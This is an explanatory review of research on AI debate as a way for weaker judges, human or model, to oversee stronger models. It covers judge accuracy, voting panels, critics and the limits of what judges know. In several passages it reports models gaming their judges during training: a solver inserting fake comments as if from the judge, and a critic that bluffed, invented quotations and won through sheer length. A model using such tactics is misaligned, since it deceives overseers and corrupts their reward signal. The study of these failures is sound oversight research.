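Carro and colleagues made a broader comparison, with 507 people across five experiments and eight models. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. One subject was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half of the human judges held a false general belief about the subject, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed.

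The table shows accuracy before and after debate. These model judges had no persona or assigned belief.

| Judge | Before | After | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | .068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

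The results are less clear-cut than the paper's title, which states that people correct their judgements through debate and weaker AI models do not. This is largely because people and models started with very different accuracy. People began below chance, partly because the researchers had recruited so many with false beliefs. Most of the models were already accurate before the debate, and a judge that starts at 85 percent can gain at most 15 points. Debate reduced wrong answers by 28 percent for people and by 37 percent for GPT-5.2. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 was not statistically significant. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, is the only judge in the table that debate clearly made less accurate.

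The human result is also modest. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. The 95 percent confidence interval for their final accuracy runs from about 47 to 68 percent, so the debate improved their accuracy but may have left them no better than guessing. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent (*p* = 1.0). Final accuracy was about nine points higher with debate than with consultancy, but a difference of that size between groups this small could be due to chance.

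Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. To test this, they had some people read a debate about one aspect of a subject and then answer a question about another. Accuracy was 50.6 percent before the debate and 58.4 percent afterwards, which was not significantly better than chance (*p* = 1.0 after correction for the number of tests). They infer that the benefit carried over because 58.4 percent is close to the 57.6 percent that people reached on the question they had seen debated. But the confidence interval for the difference between these two figures is −15 to +13 points, so the experiment would not have detected the loss of most of the benefit.

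### Giving a model a false belief

To make the models start where people did, Carro and colleagues instructed them to hold either a true or a false general belief about the subject. Average accuracy before the debate then fell to between 50 and 54 percent for the five larger models, which is similar to the human average, but it split much more sharply by belief than it did among people. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 91 percent of the time with a true belief and 13 percent with a false one. After the debate the figures were 93 and 8 percent, so each version had moved further towards the belief it was given.

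Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct. Debate raised its accuracy from 50.3 to 60.1 percent overall, and from 3.5 to 20.2 percent when it had a false belief. GPT-5.2 gained the most from debate when it had no assigned belief, but with a false one its accuracy fell from 16.7 to 5.6 percent. A researcher who used a model to estimate how stubborn people are could therefore get very different answers depending on the model.

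The instructions may partly explain why a model refuses to change its mind. They told the model to answer sincerely from the assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A model that keeps its assigned view may have failed to follow the argument, or it may have given priority to the first instruction. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A person with a false belief does not face this conflict, because nobody has asked them to keep believing it.

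They also tried altering the internal activity of three small open models to strengthen the assigned belief. Combining this with a persona and a written instruction was the most effective method, and the models then chose the statement that fitted their assigned belief 79 percent of the time. Debate still didn't significantly improve the accuracy of any of the three. Their accuracy fell by between 8 and 11 points on average, whichever method was used.

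### Voting panels

Carro and colleagues found their largest human gains when they combined several people's verdicts. A majority vote was right 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent afterwards. When they gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent (*p* = .028 in both cases). Both results combine individual verdicts from other parts of the study, so the voters never acted as a jury.

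Weighting by confidence makes sense because confident judges were right more often. Of the people who had read a debate on their question, 61.3 percent were right. Accuracy was 75 percent among those who reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, though only about a quarter of the judges were that sure. Discussing the debate in small groups did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0 percent after the debate and 62.2 percent after the discussion.

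Panels of models did worse. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some holding the true belief and some the false one, weighted voting raised accuracy from 52.5 to 55.3 percent, which could be chance. Seven copies did not do significantly better than three. Requiring the copies to reach a consensus reduced accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. Even panels in which most members held the true belief fell from 92.6 to 81.9 percent. Copies of one model are likely to share their mistakes, and the theory of juries predicts little benefit from adding jurors who make the same mistakes.

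In panels of seven drawn from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. The panel members also had different personas, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the mix of models or the mix of personas was responsible.

### When does a critic help a weak model?

Debate helps some weak judges but not others, even when the judges see everything the debaters see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* investigates why, using a simpler protocol. Alice writes a solution to a programming or logic problem. Bob, a copy of the same model, reads it and says whether he agrees. After some further argument, a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. The paper compares this protocol with open consultancy, in which the judge hears only from Alice.

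The researchers measured the judge by macro-F1 instead of accuracy, because a judge can look accurate by approving everything. Suppose that 60 of Alice's 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts them all. Accuracy is 60 percent, although the judge has done nothing. For each kind of solution, F1 is

F1 = 2*h* / (2*h* + *m* + *w*)

where *h* is the number of solutions of that kind the judge labelled correctly, *m* is the number missed, and *w* is the number of other solutions that the judge wrongly put in that category. The indiscriminate judge gets 0.75 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, about 0.38.

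| Debaters | Judge | Problems | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points |

The first three gains are statistically significant, though the one in the top row shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge. In those three pairings, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected hardly changed. Accepting fewer wrong solutions is more valuable than rejecting fewer correct ones when the verdicts serve as rewards.

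Two conditions separated the successful pairings from the others. One is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Every debater in the study, including those that didn't help, was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone isn't enough.

The judge must also check the criticism. Suppose Bob says that Alice's program crashes when it receives an empty list. The judge can work through the program with an empty list, or it can simply decide whether to believe Alice or Bob. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had done its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of cases. With a critic, that fell to between 16 and 31 percent. The judges in the successful pairings checked at least 78 percent of the time, with or without a critic.

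Both conditions held in all three successful pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either condition alone would be enough. The researchers also derived the conditions from the same five results the conditions are meant to explain. They call the conditions a hypothesis and suggest that anyone planning to use debate first measure the critic and the judge on the intended task.

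A more basic criticism is that this form of debate is not fully adversarial. Bob may agree with Alice, both can win, and neither has been trained to deceive the judge. The judge therefore gets something closer to a second opinion than to an opponent's case. The successful judges scored within three points of Bob's macro-F1, so they contributed little beyond adopting his assessment. Argument after Bob's first statement changed at most 6 percent of verdicts. A second opinion can be useful, but the case for debate depends on what happens when both sides are rewarded for winning.

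### Training against a model judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tested this by training one model to play both Alice, who solves a competition mathematics problem, and Bob, who argues that her solution is wrong. A weaker model, which stays the same throughout training, votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes favour Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

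When Alice trained without an opponent, she learned to insert comments into her solutions as if the judge had written them. Such impersonations appeared in about 90 percent of her solutions by 30 percent of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell.

Alice did not develop this kind of hacking when she had Bob as an opponent. Her accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without Bob and 77.3 percent when the researchers trained her directly on the right answers. Debate thus recovered about 45 percent of the difference between those two baselines. More importantly, her accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers who use debate because they don't have the right answers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, so they need a method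 that doesn't depend on stopping training at the right moment.

A second experiment made the judge much weaker by preventing it from reasoning privately and limiting its assessment to fewer than 50 words. Letting Alice reply to Bob's criticism helped with this judge, although it had made no difference with the stronger one. With the extra turn, Alice was nearly as accurate as she had been under the stronger judge.

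These results depended on a word limit for Bob. In early trials without one, he wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every debate, because the judge tended to believe the longer text. The researchers prevented this by limiting him to at most 150 words, which also kept him from fully explaining subtle errors. Even with a limit, Bob learned to bluff when the judge was weak, inventing quotations from Alice's solution and claiming that she had misread the question.

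*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that other researchers, who ran a similar experiment at about the same time, saw more of this judge hacking. Their solver's accuracy rose while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Both can happen because Alice, the solver, may still do best by giving correct answers even if Bob, the critic, often persuades the judge to reject correct answers. Developers who want only Alice's answers might tolerate this, but it would make the debate useless to a person who reads it to decide what to believe.

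Convincing these judges of the truth was also difficult. When the researchers rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the right verdict, whether or not Alice was correct, he improved only slowly, even though he could learn to classify her solutions accurately when that was his only task. The researchers suspect that the judge resisted persuasion or that its votes were too noisy to learn from. In either case, a critic who knows the answer can't rely on the judge to accept it.

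Judge models differ greatly in how badly they can be hacked. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models to solve school mathematics problems, with other models as judges and no debate. In one case, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 57 to 91 percent, while the share that were correct fell from 33 to 25 percent. The accepted answers were mostly fluent and wrong. A fairly strong judge accepted a solution that correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

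Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less in the end. A judge's size was a poor predictor of how often it was fooled. Wang compared three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each from a different developer, and measured the share of wrong answers that each would have rejected at first but later accepted. That share ranged from 37 to 85 percent. Wang's experiment was too small to determine whether the judge's own ability matters more than the gap between the judge and the model being trained.

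### What can model judges show about people?

If a debater learns to beat a model judge by writing at great length, designers have found a tactic that the rules allow and training rewards. They don't yet know whether it works on people, but they can easily find out by showing people some of the winning transcripts. The Brown University study of detective stories was a similar test. Manipulations that had worked on a model also influenced human verdicts, though no debater had discovered them through training.

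A protocol that works in training with a model judge could still fail with human judges. Training rewards the debaters for exploiting that model's weaknesses, not weaknesses that only people have. The debaters would not learn, for example, to tire the judge out or appeal to party loyalty. A model judge given a persona might react to such an appeal, but only as strongly as it predicts the person would.

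Model judges don't reliably show which protocol is better for people, either. In the COVID-19 study, debate beat consultancy for people and for all four model judges. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people gained from debate but not consultancy, while Claude Sonnet 4 lost accuracy with both. The models' prior knowledge may explain much of this. Researchers could reduce the problem by asking about newly written stories or unpublished events, so that people and models both start near chance.

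A better test of a stand-in would compare its verdicts with human verdicts one debate at a time, to see whether it makes the same mistakes as people. The test would need debates from late in training, after the debaters had adapted to the stand-in, and researchers would have to repeat it as training continued because the debaters keep changing. This would still take far fewer human verdicts than having people judge every debate.

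For some purposes, a model judge doesn't need to resemble a human one. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests that developers may in practice use each generation of models to judge the next. The model would then be the real judge, so researchers would need to measure its errors rather than a human's. People would still have to decide for themselves whether to trust the first model in that chain.

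## Can the judge's knowledge be fixed before the debate?

If a model judge already knows the answer, researchers can't tell whether a debate taught it anything, and a person with a false belief may need a different argument from someone with no opinion. Researchers therefore often try to settle what the judge knows before the debate. Some limit the judge's knowledge by hiding a text or inventing a subject that nobody could know. Others write a rule about what the judge may accept or measure the judge's beliefs in advance, but neither method limits what the judge knows.

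### Hiding a text

Michael and colleagues hid science fiction stories from their judges, but they also had to stop information from leaking in other ways. Each person judged only one question per story, since anyone judging a second would have remembered the quotations from the first. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so the judge saw the statements only after both debaters had submitted them.

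The debate itself also reveals the text to the judge. Each round could reveal up to 500 characters of a story that averaged about 27,700, so a judge who continued for 56 rounds could have read all of it. The penalty for extra rounds discouraged judges from continuing for anywhere near that many.

Hiding the text works only if the judge has no other source for the answer. The stories came from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and GPT-4's training data probably included them. This didn't matter while GPT-4 was a debater, because debaters are supposed to know the story, but a model judge might remember the ending. In 2024, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* hid articles from model judges and asked them questions such as whether the cystic duct is the same as the bile duct, which a model that knows some anatomy can answer without the article.

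Hiding a text from the judge, even perfectly, only withholds facts. The 2024 paper describes such judges as "artificially limited" and argues that the gap between judge and debaters should ideally come from differences in ability, because future AI systems will probably surpass people in mathematics, logic and creativity too.

### Inventing the subject

Inventing a new subject removes the risk that the judge has already seen the material. In a small simulation from 2026, a researcher had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-long descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about them. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one state's economy compared with its rival's. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, read the description and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge was either another copy of the same model or the much smaller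 Llama 3 8B.

The judge never saw the description, but it could ask a fact-checker whether the text supported a particular assertion. The fact-checker was another copy of the 70B model that had access to the text and could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The researcher controlled how much the judge could find out by changing how many questions it could ask. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

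| Questions allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

A little checking made both judges worse. When the larger judge could ask two questions, it got about 30 of 318 debates wrong, compared with six when it could ask none. The researcher then read the debates that a judge got wrong with checking but had got right without it.

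In about 60 percent of these cases, the larger judge had asked about a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater, and the fact-checker had answered "no". Once, the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty in iron "without dispute". The text recorded the payment and didn't mention a dispute, so the fact-checker should have answered "not addressed". The smaller judge's usual mistake was to ask about a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and take the confirmation as a reason to believe that debater's whole case.

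A more reliable fact-checker might therefore remove much of the harm to the larger judge. For the smaller judge, only the increase with two questions is larger than chance would easily produce, and even that calculation treats three debates on the same question as independent. The perfect score with 20 questions comes from only 39 debates, and a judge with an error rate of 1.9 percent would get all 39 right nearly half the time. All the participants were language models that were fairly old by 2026. People also trust a speaker after confirming one irrelevant fact, so the smaller judge's mistake is worth testing for in people, but the simulation can't show how often they would make it.

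An invented subject gives limited control over the judge's knowledge. The larger judge knew nothing about the three continents, but it chose the right answer in 98 percent of debates without any checking. The arguments may have revealed a lot about the right answer. In one debate about the blockade, the dishonest debater admitted both facts that the right answer depended on. The wording of the answers may also have helped, but the simulation had no direct-answering condition to test this. A judge also brings general knowledge to any invented world, such as what blockades usually do to trade.

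### Writing a rule for the judge

The experiments in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* used competition mathematics, where a solution may rely on theorems that the judge has never seen. The judge's instructions therefore allow Alice to use standard definitions and well-known facts from a typical undergraduate mathematics degree without proving them. If she cites an advanced result, such as a theorem from a research paper, without proving it in full, the judge must count her solution as incorrect. The judge decides whether a result is standard or advanced, and the instructions warn that Alice may cite results that don't exist.

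This rule fixes what the judge should concede, which can differ from what the judge knows. Suppose Alice's solution depends on 8 and 9 being the only consecutive positive whole numbers that are both perfect powers, such as squares or cubes. That is true, but the proof dates from 2002 and is far beyond undergraduate level. She should lose under the rule, even if the judge recognises the theorem and her final answer is right. She might instead claim that every continuous function has a well-defined slope somewhere. This sounds like a textbook fact but is false, and a judge who doesn't know this could still accept it despite the rule. The judge in these experiments could solve only about two-thirds of the problems on its own.

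The rule also conflicts with the judge's main instruction, which is to declare Alice the winner if her final answer is correct. The researchers scored the judge by whether it identified correct final answers, so a judge that followed the rule and rejected a correct answer because of an unproved citation would have counted as mistaken.

Many results are borderline. Zsigmondy's theorem, which concerns the prime factors of certain differences of powers, is familiar to mathematics olympiad contestants, but many mathematics graduates have never seen it. If the judge treated the theorem as standard in five of eight votes and rejected Alice's solution for citing it in the other three, her reward would be 0.625. Her usual instructions don't mention the rule, so she has to learn from her rewards which citations this judge accepts. A list of permitted theorems would remove the uncertainty, but somebody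 would have to write one for every subject.

A written rule also doesn't guarantee that the judge will follow it. The judge had instructions to ignore persuasive language, but a deliberately weakened judge was easily swayed when Bob bluffed in bold type and capital letters. The judge also came to accept Alice's unjustified claims when she trained without an opponent. When she trained against Bob, he learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, and these objections convinced the judge. The researchers based these observations on a partly automated reading of the transcripts and didn't measure how well the judge followed the citation rule. They suggest that an opponent helps enforce it.

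### Measuring beliefs first

Asking judges for their beliefs before the debate shows where they started and can also show whether hiding a text worked. In 97 percent of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge's first probability for each answer was between 35 and 65 percent, which would be unlikely if many of the judges had known the stories. Experimenters who hide or invent the facts and then measure beliefs can therefore control a judge's knowledge of one question well enough to tell whether the debate changed the judge's mind.

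A single probability reveals little about what a judge knows, so it isn't enough to predict how the judge will react to each argument. Suppose two judges both give a 50 percent chance that a shipping company is liable for some lost cargo. The first knows nothing about shipping law, while the second remembers two court cases that support opposite answers. If a debater shows that a higher court overturned one of those cases, the second judge may become almost certain, while the first may not see why it matters.

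To discover this difference, an experimenter would have to ask the judge about every fact the debaters might use, and the judge would learn from the questions which facts were important. Lang and Forré's covering belief models are meant to work without a complete list of a person's beliefs, but they remain untested.

### Proofs that hold for any judge

Theorists can often avoid the problem by treating the judge as an oracle, as in doubly-efficient debate, and leaving the judge's knowledge open. A proof relativises if it still holds when everyone involved can consult the same oracle, whatever answers the oracle gives. A relativising proof covers a judge who knows medicine and one who doesn't, so nobody has to find out what the judge knows. In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which studies how to check an AI system without a second debater, the oracle might represent human judgement or an external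 database such as the web.

The basic theorem about debate and PSPACE relativises, because its proof still works if the judge's final computation includes a question to a human.

The older method for checking a single untrusted prover does not relativise, because it turns logic into arithmetic. True becomes 1, false becomes 0, "A and B" becomes A × B, and "A or B" becomes 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B). The verifier then tests the formula at random numbers other than 0 and 1, where a false claim is very likely to produce a visible mismatch. For example, "signed and dated" equals 15 when "signed" is 5 and "dated" is 3. But a lawyer who can say whether a signed contract is fair cannot say whether the contract is fair when "signed" is 5.

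A single prover can be enough if designers assume more about the oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* proves this for two cases. In the first, the final result stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. In the second, the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, a formula containing only small powers, which does have values at numbers like 5. There is no obvious reason to expect human opinions to follow such a formula.

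Even with two debaters, leaving the judge's knowledge open limits which arguments debate can handle. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* presents a protocol that handles the same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate but is simpler to run. The paper also proves that the protocol is instance-optimal, which roughly means that no other protocol could do better on any particular problem without further assumptions about the structure of human judgements. To make debate work for less stable arguments, designers would therefore have to learn something about the judge that they can build into the protocol.

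A guarantee for every oracle is also limited, because the oracle's answers define what counts as correct. If the judge in the prime-counting game thinks that 15 is prime, the theorem guarantees a win for the debater who falsely claims there are seven primes. Theorists can therefore prove that a debate reaches the conclusion implied by the judge's answers without specifying what the judge knows. To show that the conclusion is true, they need a separate assumption, which Buhl and colleagues call good human input.

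### A judge who remembers the debate

These proofs do fix how the judge answers each question. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, represents the judge as a function H that gives each question a fixed distribution of answers, so the judge has no memory. The chance that H calls a study flawed is the same at the start of a debate as after two hours of argument about sampling methods. By then, a human judge may have learned what a control group is, become tired, or started to expect a flaw because the last three studies had one.

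A frozen language model comes close to H, since researchers can show it each question as if for the first time. Nobody can reset a person, but designers could put each leaf question to a different person who hasn't followed the debate. H would then describe the group they choose these people from. Using a different person each time keeps learning and fatigue from affecting the answers, but newcomers may not understand the question without hearing what came before it.

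Designers could instead include the whole transcript in the question. H would then receive "Is this study flawed, given everything argued so far?", and its answer could depend on the earlier argument without H needing memory. But the debaters write the transcript, so they would choose most of H's input.

Suppose Alice makes ten statements and can word each in two ways. If Bob's replies stay fixed, the same final question can reach the judge in 1,024 versions. A judge who answers 99 percent of them correctly still gets about ten wrong, and Alice needs only one of those. When she trained without an opponent, she learned to insert fake comments from the judge, which shows that training can discover such inputs. Any limit on the judge's errors would also have to cover transcripts that debaters had written to cause errors, which makes the induced distribution even harder to predict.

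Doubly-efficient debate reduces this danger by showing the human judge only the disputed step and the lines it depends on. This gives the debaters much less text they can use to influence the judge's answer, but it also leaves the judge with less to help them understand the step.

### A judge from 1800

If the theorem holds whatever the judge knows, it should also hold for someone who has never heard of a computer. A critic of debate imagined travelling back to 1800 and trying to convince someone of the claim "Today I played Fortnite" while an equally knowledgeable opponent denied it. The traveller would seemingly have to explain electricity, computers and the internet before explaining that Fortnite is a video game. The critic also suspected that some ideas might be too hard for a judge to understand.

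Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the judge doesn't need to understand all of this. A full justification that used only what a person in 1800 knew or could check might be a tree of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ claims, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but one debate follows a single path through that tree. If the opponent denies that electricity exists, the debate might end with the claim that two balloons repel each other slightly after someone rubs them on hair. (Rubber balloons came a little later, but two glass rods rubbed with silk also repel each other.) The judge checks this one claim and accepts the rest because an opponent determined to win could find nothing better to attack.

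On this view, the judge's starting knowledge affects where a debate has to end more than it affects which questions the debate can settle. The reply depends on several other assumptions.

Debate can only work if there is a tree of arguments that the judge can follow. Shah agreed that debate would fail with dogs as judges, because dogs lack the basic level of reasoning needed to work towards any idea step by step. He thought people might have reached that level but didn't claim to know. If they haven't, AI systems could know things that no debate would make clear to a person.

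The judge also has to understand the claims along the path. A claim about glass rods can't settle anything unless the judge understands how the rods relate to electricity and how electricity relates to the game. Another participant in the discussion illustrated this problem with schemes, objects in advanced geometry that take a long time to explain to anyone without the background. They hoped that a debater could often state one useful property of a scheme without explaining the whole concept, much as people use a telephone without knowing how it works.

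The opponent has to find the weak branch, and obfuscated arguments can make that impossible. The judge must also be patient enough to follow the path to its end. If every claim in a tree of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ claims split into two, the path would be about 1,000 steps long, though Shah didn't expect real debates to need nearly that many.

In the critic's last example, present-day physics is fundamentally wrong and both debaters know it. The liar can argue within the physics that the judge already believes, while the honest debater has to introduce a strange new theory. Shah agreed that a short debate would reward the liar. The critic came to think that in a longer debate, the honest debater could first show where the familiar theory fails and then introduce the new one gradually.

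The judge from 1800 might well believe, as many chemists then did, that heat is a fluid stored in matter. An honest debater could cite Count Rumford's recent experiment at a cannon factory, which showed that a blunt drill produces heat for as long as horses keep turning it. If the heat came from a limited store of fluid, it should run out. The judge can grasp that objection in a minute, but defenders of the fluid theory had answers to Rumford, and the theory survived for decades. A judge who stopped after the first reply might still choose the wrong side.

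### Questions nobody can answer yet

In real use, designers can't keep outside information from the judge, and a debate about an invented subject doesn't help someone with a real question. Designers can still write rules about what the judge should accept. These rules work best where people already share a standard, such as the undergraduate degree in mathematics, but AI safety research has no comparable standard.

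Designers can also measure what their judges believe before the first debate, but the measurement will go out of date. Judges learn from the debates they read, and some leave and are replaced. In the plan that Buhl and colleagues describe, the debaters also keep training during deployment, so they will keep finding new questions to put to the judge.

For these reasons, nobody can fix a working judge's knowledge permanently, but developers can keep testing how well the judge handles the questions that come up. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the experiments with critics on programming and logic problems, recommends an audit before anyone uses debate to reward answers to a new kind of question. The audit should cover both the critic's advantage over the judge and the judge's own checking, the two conditions from those experiments.

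On any question, developers could watch whether the judge does its own checking. But comparing the critic's accuracy with the judge's requires known answers, so they would have to use easier questions or wait until someone has settled some of the hard ones.
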